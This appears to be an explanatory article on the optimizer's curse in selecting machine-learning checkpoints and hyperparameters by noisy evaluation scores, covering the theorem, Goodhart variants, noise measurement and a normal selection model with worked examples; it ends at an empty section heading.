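# The optimizer's curse in choosing model checkpoints and hyperparameters by noisy scores

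## What the optimizer's curse is and why picking a checkpoint invokes it

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option that scores best on an imperfect evaluation to turn out worse than its score. Every score contains some random error, and picking the highest score favours options whose error happened to be positive, so the winner's score is too high on average even if the evaluation is unbiased for each option. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several investments and an executive picks the one with the highest estimate. Developers of machine-learning models make a similar choice when they train many versions of a model, score them all and keep the best scorer.

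### Candidates and evaluators

A machine-learning model consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training program adjusts in many small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at some point during training. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) define checkpoint selection as choosing which checkpoint to keep from a completed training run. They studied supervised fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on example answers. Across their original 75 runs, the best and worst checkpoints of the same run differed by a median of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy.

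Developers also choose among random seeds and hyperparameters. A random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and it determines the random features of a run, such as the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. A hyperparameter is a setting that ordinary training does not change. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) describes the usual arrangement as two nested loops, an inner loop that fits the parameters and an outer loop that adjusts the hyperparameters to do well on some criterion. Many hyperparameters are coefficients. In reinforcement learning, for example, where a model learns to earn a higher reward, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is a coefficient times the KL divergence, which measures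 how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of the model it started as.

Each checkpoint, seed or setting being compared is a candidate, and whatever scores the candidates is the evaluator. The simplest evaluator is a validation set, which contains examples that developers keep out of training and use to compare models. When a task has no single correct answer, developers may use a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between answers to give any answer a score. They may also use an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to grade answers or pick the better of two.

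The selection set is the set of items used to score the candidates. A candidate's true quality is the average result it would get on unlimited fresh cases, judged by what the developers care about, and nobody observes it directly. The default is the choice someone would make without looking at the scores, such as the last checkpoint or the standard setting.

### The theorem

Let q_i be the true quality of candidate i and s_i its score. The scores are unbiased if, for each candidate, the average of s_i over many repetitions of the evaluation would equal q_i. Let w be the candidate with the highest score. The winner's inflation is s_w − q_w, and Smith and Winkler proved that with unbiased scores the average inflation is at least zero.

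The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in two steps. Let j be the candidate that is truly best. Which candidate that is does not depend on the scores, so j stays fixed however the evaluation comes out. Then

q_w − s_w ≤ q_j − s_w ≤ q_j − s_j.

The left inequality holds because no candidate has higher true quality than j. The right one holds because no candidate has a higher score than w. Since j is fixed, its score is unbiased, so q_j − s_j averages zero. The winner's true quality minus its score therefore averages zero or less.

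The proof allows errors that are correlated, not normally distributed, or larger for some candidates than for others, but it requires unbiased scores. If an evaluator marks every candidate ten points too low, the winner may be underrated too.

Rearranging the same quantities shows where the inflation comes from:

s_w − q_w = (q_j − q_w) + (s_w − s_j) + (s_j − q_j).

The term q_j − q_w is the selection regret, the quality lost by keeping w when j was available. The term s_w − s_j is w's lead over j in score. Neither can be negative, and the remaining term, the error in j's score, averages zero. So average inflation equals average regret plus average lead, and it is zero only if the truly best candidate always gets the top score or ties for it.

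### Three equal options and three unequal ones

Smith and Winkler illustrate the theorem with three options that all have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is 0.85 above the option's true value. This gap is proportional to the standard deviation of the error, so if that is 4 points, the top-scoring of three equally good candidates will look 3.4 points better than it is, on average. The average gap is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, so it grows more slowly as options are added.

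Suppose a training run leaves 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer scores each one on 200 test prompts. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average about 76%, and the developer will seem to have found a checkpoint six points better than the rest.

Inflation is worst when the candidates are equally good, because even a perfect evaluator could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with an error of one standard deviation. The disappointments they published for this case in 2006 are wrong because of a mistake in the simulation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the right ones, but the wrong figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

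| Gap Δ between neighbouring options | Average disappointment as printed in 2006 (wrong) | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The printed figures suggest that the curse almost disappears once the options differ by about as much as the noise. But at that gap, 1.0, the corrected figure is still 0.54, nearly two and a half times the printed value, and at a gap of 2.0 it is four times the printed value. The last column shows that at a gap of 1.0 the decision maker picks a wrong option 27% of the time. Each wrong pick loses at least one unit of value, so regret accounts for at least half of the disappointment (0.27 of 0.54). With no gap, regret is zero and the whole 0.85 is overestimation.

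These examples assume independent errors, but the errors of candidates scored on the same prompts are not quite independent, since an unusually easy batch of prompts raises every score. This shared error weakens the curse. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two options of equal value whose estimates are each equally likely to be high or low. If the estimates are independent, at least one is high 75% of the time, so the winner usually looks better than it is. If they always move together, the winner's estimate is high only half the time and the bias disappears.

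A larger selection set reduces the bias but does not remove it in practice. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better than the current version on a small selection set. They then compared the final version's score on that set with its accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. The score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The loops used the same items in every round, so these figures include the effect of reuse as well as the effect of a single choice.

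### How the idea reached machine learning

Oil companies ran into this effect decades before it was called the optimizer's curse. In a 1971 article, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why companies had earned so little from leases in the Gulf of Mexico. By their reckoning, the Gulf had paid less than a local credit union, excluding the years before 1950, when land was cheap. Companies submitted sealed bids for each tract based on their own estimates of the oil beneath it. The engineers hypothesized that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize", as quoted in *On Competitive Bidding*. A company whose estimates were correct on average across all the tracts it bid on could still overpay for the ones it won. According to the trade magazine AAPG Explorer, the phrase "winner's curse" first appeared in the 1971 article.

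The economist Thaler (1988) suggested a classroom version in which the teacher auctions a jar of coins to the students. The average bid will very probably fall short of the jar's value, and the winning bid will exceed it.

The optimizer's curse can affect a single person comparing estimates, without the rival bidders an auction needs. K. C. Brown described the resulting bias in 1974 for forecasts of revenue from capital projects. Harrison and March, writing on management in 1984, called the gap between what a decision delivers and what the decision maker expected "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler credit both works and complain that decision analysts hardly knew of the effect. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) recalls that he, Rogard and Lu independently worked out a closely related result for decision trees in which many small choices feed into one overall estimate, and published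 it in 2007.

Cawley and Talbot showed that choosing hyperparameters can overfit, just as fitting parameters can. They drew 1,000 data sets of 64 examples each from an artificial distribution that they knew exactly, so they could calculate a classifier's true error at every step of tuning. They tuned the classifier on each data set by four-fold cross-validation, which trains on three quarters of the data, tests on the remaining quarter, and repeats this until each quarter has been the test set. The cross-validation error kept falling throughout, but the true error fell for roughly the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the tuning was fitting random quirks of the sample.

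Cawley and Talbot argue that in a criterion for choosing between settings, low variance matters at least as much as the absence of bias. If a criterion is off by a similar amount for every setting, its best score can still fall close to the truly best setting, whereas the best score from an unbiased but noisy criterion may fall almost anywhere.

### Goodhart effects, regressional and extremal

Discussions of AI often treat the optimizer's curse together with Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control, which is commonly paraphrased as "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Causal Goodhart involves an intervention that changes how the measure relates to the goal,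 and adversarial Goodhart involves another agent who exploits the measure. The other two can arise from selection alone, so they apply directly to choosing a checkpoint.

Regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a proxy necessarily selects for noise as well, is the optimizer's curse under another name. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G the goal. If M is a candidate's score and G its true quality, this is the situation in Smith and Winkler's three-option example. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable wherever the measure is inexact, but its consequences are comparatively mild. If the scores are equally noisy and nothing else is known about the candidates, the top scorer is still the best guess, and only its score needs correcting. All the remedies address the random error, by scoring more items, scoring the winner again on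 fresh ones, or, as Smith and Winkler propose, using Bayesian methods to pull high estimates back towards prior expectations.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the measure was too simple, like a straight line that fits a curve well over the range of the collected data and badly beyond it. Sometimes the system itself behaves differently there. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. A learned reward model can fail in the same way. It may predict people's preferences well for ordinary answers, but a candidate trained for a long time under a weak KL penalty can produce answers quite unlike those the reward model learned from.

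More data of the same kind do not fix this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a deliberately stylized example in which an analyst fits a straight line to the outcomes of past treatments and picks the treatment with the highest predicted outcome. This is the most extreme treatment available, where data are sparse. The model is accurate and calibrated on the historical data, the past treatments were assigned at random, and the analyst splits the sample as recommended, yet the chosen treatment has no benefit. Splitting the sample does not help because the error comes from the model's straight-line form.

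It helps to evaluate the winning candidate without using the faulty model. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses the same problem, in which optimizing against a learned model exploits its prediction errors even if it is highly accurate on its training data. The paper avoids the inflated estimate by reweighting real outcomes from test data not used in the optimization. A developer with a reward model can similarly check the winning candidate by other means, such as human ratings. Scoring a thousand more prompts with the same reward model would reduce sampling noise but would not correct the model's errors.

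Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, coined "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. A powerful optimizer that maximizes a proxy for what people value will in effect seek out the places where the proxy exceeds the real value, whether because of noise or a flaw in the proxy's definition. He had in mind AI systems that search enormous spaces of possible actions. A developer comparing 20 checkpoints searches a tiny space, but if the reward model that scores the checkpoints was also used to train them, training has already searched a much larger one.

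### Three harms that are easy to confuse

When people refer to the optimizer's curse in model selection, they may mean that the winner's score is inflated, that a better candidate lost, or that the winner is worse than the default. These problems call for different responses, and the winner's score can be inflated even when the winner is the best candidate and no worse than the default.

In the illustration with 20 checkpoints that are all truly at 70%, the winner's score is about six points too high, though the developer could not have chosen a better checkpoint. The error harms anyone who believes the 76%, such as a manager who compares it with a competitor's unbiased 73%. Gelman attributes the curse to a naive estimate that is too optimistic about what the optimizer's decisions will yield, not to bad decisions.

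Suppose instead that one checkpoint's true score is 74% and the other 19 stay at 70%. With 200 prompts and independent errors, the better checkpoint gets the highest measured score only about three times in ten. Otherwise, the developer picks a checkpoint whose true score is four points lower, and that loss is called selection regret. Correcting the winner's score afterwards doesn't recover the loss, so the developer needs a more precise comparison before choosing.

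The regret is the same whichever checkpoint was the default, but whether the developer has also done worse than the default depends on which one it was. If the 74% checkpoint came from the middle of the run and the last one is at 70%, choosing by score never does worse than keeping the last checkpoint and does four points better three times in ten. If the 74% checkpoint is the last one, choosing by score loses four points seven times in ten, and the developer would have done better to ignore the scores.

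The danger is greater when the default is already well measured and the alternatives are not. A commenter on the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled as holding 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. In the commenter's draw, the highest label was 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins, 15 fewer than the label promised and five fewer than the accurately labeled box holds.

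Cawley and Talbot found this kind of loss in real data. On 13 benchmark data sets, they compared a classifier that had a single scale setting for all the input features with a version that had a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version could reproduce the simpler one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. After actual tuning, however, the simpler version had a significantly lower test error on most of the data sets, and the flexible one was significantly better on only one, because the extra settings let the tuning fit more noise. On the "heart" data set, the flexible version did better on the tuning criterion (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but misclassified 22.8% of the test cases, against 16.7% for the simpler one.

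Recent work on language models also shows that these harms can occur separately. When Hu and Tang enlarged the selection set, the inflation of the final score shrank, but the real improvement on unseen items grew only on TREC, a question-classification task, and not on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Chang, Zhang and Wu point to a related gap in the evidence on checkpoints. A selection method can beat the common practice of choosing by validation loss, the model's average prediction error on the validation set, without being any better than keeping the final checkpoint.

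## Measuring the noise in the scores and predicting the inflation

How far a winner's score overstates its quality depends on how noisy the scores are and how much the candidates really differ, and developers can estimate both. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models by reinforcement learning, the developers describe discovering late how noisy their scores were. They had been picking checkpoints on 36 questions, where an accuracy near 50% has a 95% confidence band of about 16 points on either side. When they scored the checkpoints again on 500 samples, the peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points, and the gaps they had been selecting on were smaller than the noise. The best version in its family on the small set was still the best on the large one, but by less than they had thought.

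### Items, answers and judges

Random error in a score comes from the random selection of test items, the model's sampling of its answers, the judge's grading and the training run. Each source needs its own measurement, because repeating one step shows only the noise from that step.

A developer's 200 prompts are one sample of all the prompts that users might write. If a candidate answers a share p of all possible prompts correctly, its score on n randomly drawn prompts has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). In the illustration with 200 prompts and 70% correct, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.24 points. Rerunning the same prompts does not reveal this error. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) describes two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. A second run would give the same result, but over different sets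 of 100 questions each total has a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of two is almost no evidence that one model is better.

Language models usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang calls this prediction noise and calls the effect of the item draw data noise. The variance of a single graded answer is the sum of the two:

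total variance = variance across prompts of the average score + average across prompts of the variance between attempts.

With right-or-wrong grading, the variance of a single score is p(1−p) for a model with accuracy p, but the split between randomness across attempts and differences across prompts varies from model to model. A model with 70% accuracy might have a 70% chance of success on every prompt, in which case averaging enough repeated attempts would remove nearly all the noise. It might instead solve 70% of the prompts every time and the rest never, in which case repeated attempts would not reduce the noise.

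A developer can measure prediction noise by collecting several answers to each prompt, computing the variance of their scores for each prompt, averaging these variances and dividing by the number of prompts. A common alternative is to run the whole evaluation a few times and take the variance of the overall scores. Both methods estimate the same quantity, but in a simulation by Wang with 100 prompts and five runs, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual prompts.

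*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) scored fixed checkpoints on competition mathematics under three sampling seeds, averaging 32 answers per problem. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83 problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points on sets of 30. The paper therefore treats differences of a point or less on 30 problems as noise. That threshold covers noise from sampling answers, but not from the choice of problems. If a model's chance of success varies between problems with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over 30 randomly drawn problems would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. With less averaging, the sampling seed alone can change which model scores higher. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) used 16 fixed seeds and found that under particular seeds some small models matched or beat larger ones. Scores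 were least stable on small test sets.

Turning sampling off doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. Hu and Tang's models always chose the most probable next word, yet up to 9.8% of their answers to GSM8K problems switched between right and wrong across two runs of the same model with the same instruction. They found that long answers were the most sensitive to how the server groups requests into batches.

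An LLM judge can grade the same answer differently from call to call. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) tested whether comparing two answers is less noisy than rating each on a scale. It had a single judge model rate each of 1,086 expert-annotated creative writing responses five times and compare each of 1,037 pairs five times. The variance between ratings of the same response, averaged over responses, measures the judge's inconsistency. If that variance is v and the judge grades each of n answers r times, the inconsistency adds v/(rn) to the variance of a candidate's score. The variance across items computed directly from judged scores already includes this noise, so adding it again would double-count it. Repeated grading does not reveal consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers.

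### Choosing weights and choosing a recipe

Whether the difference between two runs that vary only in random seed counts as noise depends on what the developer is choosing. If they will ship the weights they tested, and a lucky seed made those weights better, the gain is real because the weights stay better. If they are choosing a learning rate or data mixture for future training, the next run will have a new seed, so the winning setting loses whatever part of its lead came from the old one.

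*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes judging recipes from single runs and so, by its own account, assuming that the noise was zero. To check, the researchers retrained one recipe while changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the weights being fine-tuned and the order of the data. They kept the benchmark fixed and turned answer sampling off. The variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar that people usually quote for a benchmark score.

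Other measurements of this noise differ widely. Three independent runs of the method in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* varied by only 0.3 points. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models five times, changing only the seed, and measured how harmful the answers were. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. A developer comparing two recipes with one run each could easily have attributed that gap to the recipe.

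Training many copies of a model takes a lot of compute, so Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a measure of noise that needs less. They trained 20 models of about a billion parameters, ten differing in their initial weights and ten in the order of the training data, and scored their checkpoints. Over the last 30 checkpoints, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points. Across benchmarks, the variation among a single run's final checkpoints correlated strongly with the variation due to initialisation (R² of 0.82) and data order (0.86). A developer with one run can thus tell which benchmarks are noisy, although a high correlation doesn't mean that the two kinds of variation are equally large.

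All of these measurements reuse the same test items, so a seed that scores well may have better weights or may just happen to suit those items. Wang compares the gap between each pair of training seeds with the gap that the random choice of questions could produce. On Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance would explain. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest ending to a passage, fewer did. There would therefore have been little reason to pick the best seed by its HellaSwag score, even for someone who meant to deploy those exact weights.

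### The normal selection model

A simple model predicts how much of a winner's lead is real. It assumes that the true qualities of K candidates are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s (the real spread). Each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation e (the noise).

The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The highest of K independent standard normal draws averages κ_K, which gives the winner's average lead in score over the average candidate:

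measured lead = κ_K √(s² + e²).

The next step is to predict a candidate's quality from its score. When two quantities are jointly normal, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line, whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. The error is independent of quality, so the covariance of quality and score is just the variance of quality, s². The slope is the reliability:

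reliability = s²/(s² + e²).

If a candidate scores ten points above average and the reliability is 0.3, its quality is on average three points above. The same line applies to the winner, because the choice depends only on the scores, and once a candidate's own score is known, the others' scores contain no further information about its quality. Therefore

true lead = reliability × measured lead = κ_K s²/√(s² + e²),

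inflation = measured lead − true lead = κ_K e²/√(s² + e²).

Hu and Tang derive these formulas in a more general form and trace them to the breeder's equation. When a breeder mates only the best animals, the offspring's lead over the herd average equals the parents' lead multiplied by the heritable share of the variation, which corresponds to reliability in these formulas.

In the illustration with 20 candidates and 200 prompts, e is 3.24 points. If the real spread s is 1.5 points, the reliability is 2.25/(2.25 + 10.5), or 0.18. With κ_20 = 1.87, the winner's measured lead averages 6.7 points, of which 1.2 are real and 5.5 are inflation. The inflation was about six points when the candidates were equally good, so a modest real spread hardly reduces it. The table keeps the same 20 invented candidates and changes only the number of prompts.

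| Prompts | Noise e | Reliability | Measured lead | True lead | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 | 0.05 | 12.4 | 0.6 | 11.8 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 0.18 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| 800 | 1.6 | 0.46 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 3,200 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

As the evaluation becomes less noisy, the winner's measured lead shrinks and its true lead grows. With no noise, both leads would be 2.8 points.

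A common shortcut replaces κ_K with √(2 ln K), but it is accurate only for very large K. For 20 candidates it gives 2.45 instead of 1.87. Hu and Tang point out that for four candidates it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03.

The same arithmetic gives the share of the winner's lead that remains after retraining. Suppose the 20 candidates are hyperparameter settings, each trained once, and the real spread of 1.5 points combines a spread of 0.9 between settings with a spread of 1.2 between seeds (0.81 + 1.44 = 2.25). The winning weights are 1.2 points better than average. If the developer retrains with the winning setting and a new seed, only the part of the lead due to the setting remains, which is 0.81/2.25 of it, or 0.4 points. With unlimited prompts, the winning weights would lead by 2.8 points and the retrained model by 1.0. To improve the choice of setting further, the developer would have to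 train each one with several seeds.

Heineman and colleagues give some evidence that spread and noise matter together. They trained small models on each of 25 collections of training text, then checked how often these models ranked a pair of collections in the same order as billion-parameter models did. Across benchmarks, the ratio of the spread between models to the noise correlated with this agreement at 0.79, while neither spread nor noise alone predicted it well.

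### Scoring every candidate on the same items

The model so far assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, as they would be if each candidate had its own 200 prompts. In practice all 20 candidates usually answer the same 200 prompts, so they share part of the error. Hu and Tang split the noise into a shared part, e_c, and a part specific to each candidate, e_η, so that e² = e_c² + e_η². The shared error adds the same amount to every score and cannot change the ranking, so e_η replaces e in the formulas for the lead, the reliability and the inflation. The shared error still makes the winner's reported score less certain, but it averages zero on a fresh set of items and adds no bias.

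Only prompts on which two candidates get different results help to separate them. If the candidates disagree on a share d of the prompts and their accuracies differ by Δ, the difference between their results has a per-prompt variance of d − Δ². This difference contains an error from each candidate, so e_η² is half the variance divided by the number of prompts n. If two candidates with 70% accuracy succeeded and failed independently, they would disagree on 42% of prompts, and e_η would be the full 3.24 points.

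Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most evaluations, the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1−p), about half of what independent errors would give. At 70% accuracy, this means that two models disagree on 21% of prompts and e_η is 2.3 points. In the illustration, the reliability then rises from 0.18 to 0.30, the measured lead falls to 5.1 points, the true lead rises to 1.5, and the inflation falls from 5.5 to 3.6. The developer only has to give every candidate the same prompts to get this improvement.

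Pairing cancels much of the data noise, because similar models find the same questions hard. Most of the remaining noise usually comes from answer sampling, which each model does independently, so averaging several answers per prompt can then help a great deal. Wang calculates the effect of both methods for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models near 50% accuracy. With separate error bars and one answer per problem, two models must differ by about 11 points to reach the conventional 5% significance level. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

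Wang reanalysed two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, scoring them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. One run scored higher than the other at every step. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task and 3.5 after averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints. This averaging is suitable for comparing training recipes, but it blurs the differences between the five checkpoints for a developer who must pick one of them.

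Whether to collect repeated answers or new prompts depends on which is scarce. Let D be the paired data variance per prompt and P the prediction variance, each halved to give one candidate's share. With m answers to each of n prompts, the noise variance is (D + P/m)/n. For a fixed total of m × n answers, the variance is smallest at m = 1, so a new prompt reduces noise at least as much as another answer to an old one. But new prompts may need expert labels, while repeated answers need only computing time. In the illustration, if nearly all of the paired noise is answer sampling, four answers to each of the 200 prompts raise the reliability from 0.30 to 0.63. The true lead becomes 2.2 points and the inflation 1.3. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the proportions may differ for judged writing or conversation.

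### How many candidates there really are

Neighbouring checkpoints share almost all of their training, so they have similar quality and tend to answer the same prompts correctly. Twenty of them therefore offer fewer chances of a lucky score than twenty unrelated models. The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would give the winner the same average lead.

As an extreme version of the illustration, suppose the 20 checkpoints are five groups of four identical copies. The effective number of checkpoints is then five, and κ falls from 1.87 to 1.16. With the original noise of 3.24 points, the true lead falls from 1.2 to 0.7 points and the inflation from 5.5 to 3.4. Near-duplicates therefore reduce the inflation, but they also reduce what the developer can gain by choosing.

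The runs in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end, which gave 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run. Saving every five steps would have produced about five times as many checkpoints with little more variety. A rough guess at the effective number of independent candidates is often enough, because κ changes slowly with that number. Going from 20 to 10 lowers κ by less than a fifth.

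*What Broke & Why* reports shrinkage of 7 to 11 points on 36 questions with accuracy near 50%, where the standard error e is 8.3 points. If the candidates were equally good and their errors independent, the inflation would average about 7 points for the best of three and 10.6 for the best of six. The shrinkage is therefore roughly what we would expect from choosing among three to six independent candidates, though errors shared between checkpoints could produce the same shrinkage with more checkpoints.

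Replacing e with e_η and also cutting K can make the predicted inflation too low, because the average disagreement between candidates already reflects some of the similarity between neighbours. A developer can avoid this double counting, and the need to guess an effective number of candidates, by running a simulation. The developer computes the covariance between every two candidates' results across prompts and divides it by the number of prompts to get the covariance of their score errors. The simulation then draws many sets of normal errors with those covariances and averages the largest error in each set. This average is the inflation to expect if all the candidates are equally good.

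### Estimating the spread and the noise

Estimating s and e starts with a table that has a row for each prompt and a column for each candidate. Each cell holds 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, though it can instead hold an average over repeated answers or a judge's grade. Overall accuracies are not enough, because they don't show which prompts two candidates disagreed on.

For every pair of candidates, the developer subtracts one column of scores from the other and takes the variance of the differences. Averaging these variances over all pairs, halving the result and dividing by the number of prompts gives e_η². The developer then computes the variance of the candidates' overall scores. This variance includes both real spread and noise, so subtracting e_η² leaves an estimate of the real spread, s².

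In the illustration, suppose that pairs disagree on 21% of the 200 prompts on average and differ little in accuracy. Then e_η² is 0.21/2/200, or 5.25 squared percentage points. If the 20 scores have a standard deviation of 2.74 points, their variance is 7.5, so s² is 7.5 − 5.25 = 2.25. The real spread is therefore 1.5 points, and the reliability is 2.25/7.5 = 0.30.

This estimate of s is very uncertain. With 20 independent candidates, the variance of their scores has a standard error of about 32%, or 2.4 here, which is larger than the estimated s² of 2.25. The data are therefore compatible both with no real differences between candidates and with a real spread above 2 points. The noise is easier to estimate because every prompt contributes to the estimate. A developer can repeat the calculation with s at zero and at 2 points to see whether the decision changes.

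Sometimes the subtraction gives a negative number because the scores happen to vary less than expected from noise. The usual response is to set s² to zero, but this makes the estimate too high on average when candidates barely differ. Hu and Tang saw this bias in their estimates of reliability. Pooling the calculation over several similar training runs makes the estimate less variable.

The developer can also check the prediction without assuming normal errors by picking a winner on a random half of the prompts, measuring how far its lead drops on the other half, and repeating this over many random splits. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes such a test with 200 splits per run. Scores on half the prompts have twice the noise variance, so the drop overstates the inflation of a choice made on the full set.

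### Where the normal model fails

With few items, scores move in coarse steps and cannot pass 100%. On 36 questions, one more correct answer raises the score by 2.8 points, and several candidates may tie for first place. If 20 equally good candidates each have a true accuracy of 95%, the noise formula gives 3.6 points, and multiplying by κ_20 predicts an inflation of 6.8 points. That is impossible, because a perfect score is only 5 points above the true accuracy. In cases like this, a developer can simulate right and wrong answers directly instead of drawing errors from a normal distribution.

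The noise estimate is also unreliable on very small sets. Two candidates may agree on all 16 items of a selection set by chance, which makes the estimated noise between them zero. To prevent this, Hu and Tang kept the estimated variance per item at or above 1/n in the acceptance rules they tested.

Real differences between candidates may be far from normally distributed too. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers corrupted 40% of the labels in a classification task and trained a Llama-2 model on it. They then repeated the training with three more seeds. One model showed no damage, another lost 11%, and the third collapsed. They suggest that the corruption had brought training close to a threshold, where the initial weights and the order of the data could determine the outcome.

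A single collapsed run can make the formulas badly wrong, because it enlarges s although it has no chance of winning. Suppose that 19 candidates have a true accuracy of 70% and one has collapsed to 40%. The standard deviation of their true accuracies is 6.7 points. With 200 prompts and independent errors, the formulas give a reliability of 0.81, a true lead of 11.3 points over the average and an inflation of 2.6 points. The average true accuracy is 68.5%, so the predicted accuracy of the winner is almost 80%. The winner is actually one of the 19 candidates at 70%, and its score is about 6 points too high.

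Hu and Tang found a milder form of the problem when language models rewrote instructions, because an occasional rewrite was catastrophically bad. They compared the share of the winner's measured lead that remained on separate items with the predicted share. Across their settings, the formula based on a normal distribution had an average error of 0.064 and overstated reliability where extreme differences were common. Using the actual distribution of differences cut the average error to 0.034.

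Few developers know that distribution, but they can remove candidates that obviously cannot win before estimating s. A checkpoint 30 points below the rest is nine standard errors away on 200 prompts, so a rough evaluation is enough to discard it. Developers can also remove early checkpoints from a run that was still improving quickly. The cutoff should exclude only candidates far below the rest, because keeping just the top few scores would select on noise again and make the remaining spread look smaller than it is.

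## Deciding whether to select at all or keep a default

The default is often better than the average candidate. The last checkpoint has had the most training, and a standard setting has usually worked for many people. Selecting by score helps only if the winner's expected true lead over the average candidate is larger than the default's.

In the illustration with 20 candidates and 200 prompts, the winner's true quality is about 1.2 points above the average candidate's. Suppose the developer knows from earlier runs that the last checkpoint tends to be 1.5 points better than average. Keeping the last checkpoint is then 0.3 points better than selecting the winner, even though the winner's measured score will be about 6.7 points above the average score.

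The formula for the true lead puts the break-even point between selecting and keeping the default at about 375 prompts if errors are independent. If every candidate answers the same prompts and this halves the noise variance, as it does for typical pairs of models, the break-even point falls to about 190 prompts, so the developer's 200 would just about justify selecting. Without noise, the winner would lead by 2.8 points, so no evaluation, however large, justifies selecting if the default's head start is bigger than that.

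The weak point in this calculation is the real spread of 1.5 points, which is hard to estimate from 20 scores. If the real spread is zero, selecting gains nothing, but if it is 2 points, the winner leads by 2.0 and beats the default. Earlier runs of the same kind are a better guide. For each one, the developer can pick a winner by the usual rule, score it and the default on a fresh set, and record the difference. The average difference over several runs estimates the gain from selecting and doesn't require knowing the spread. One compromise is to keep the default unless a challenger leads by a wide margin, which has to be wider when the scores are less reliable.

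A setting is a default only if nobody chose it by its score. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that people who try several ways of preparing their data, such as different methods of filling in missing values, often don't realise that they are tuning. A developer who tries four prompt templates, keeps the best and calls it the standard setting has also made a selection, so its score is inflated like that of any other selected setting.

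### Choosing among the checkpoints of one run

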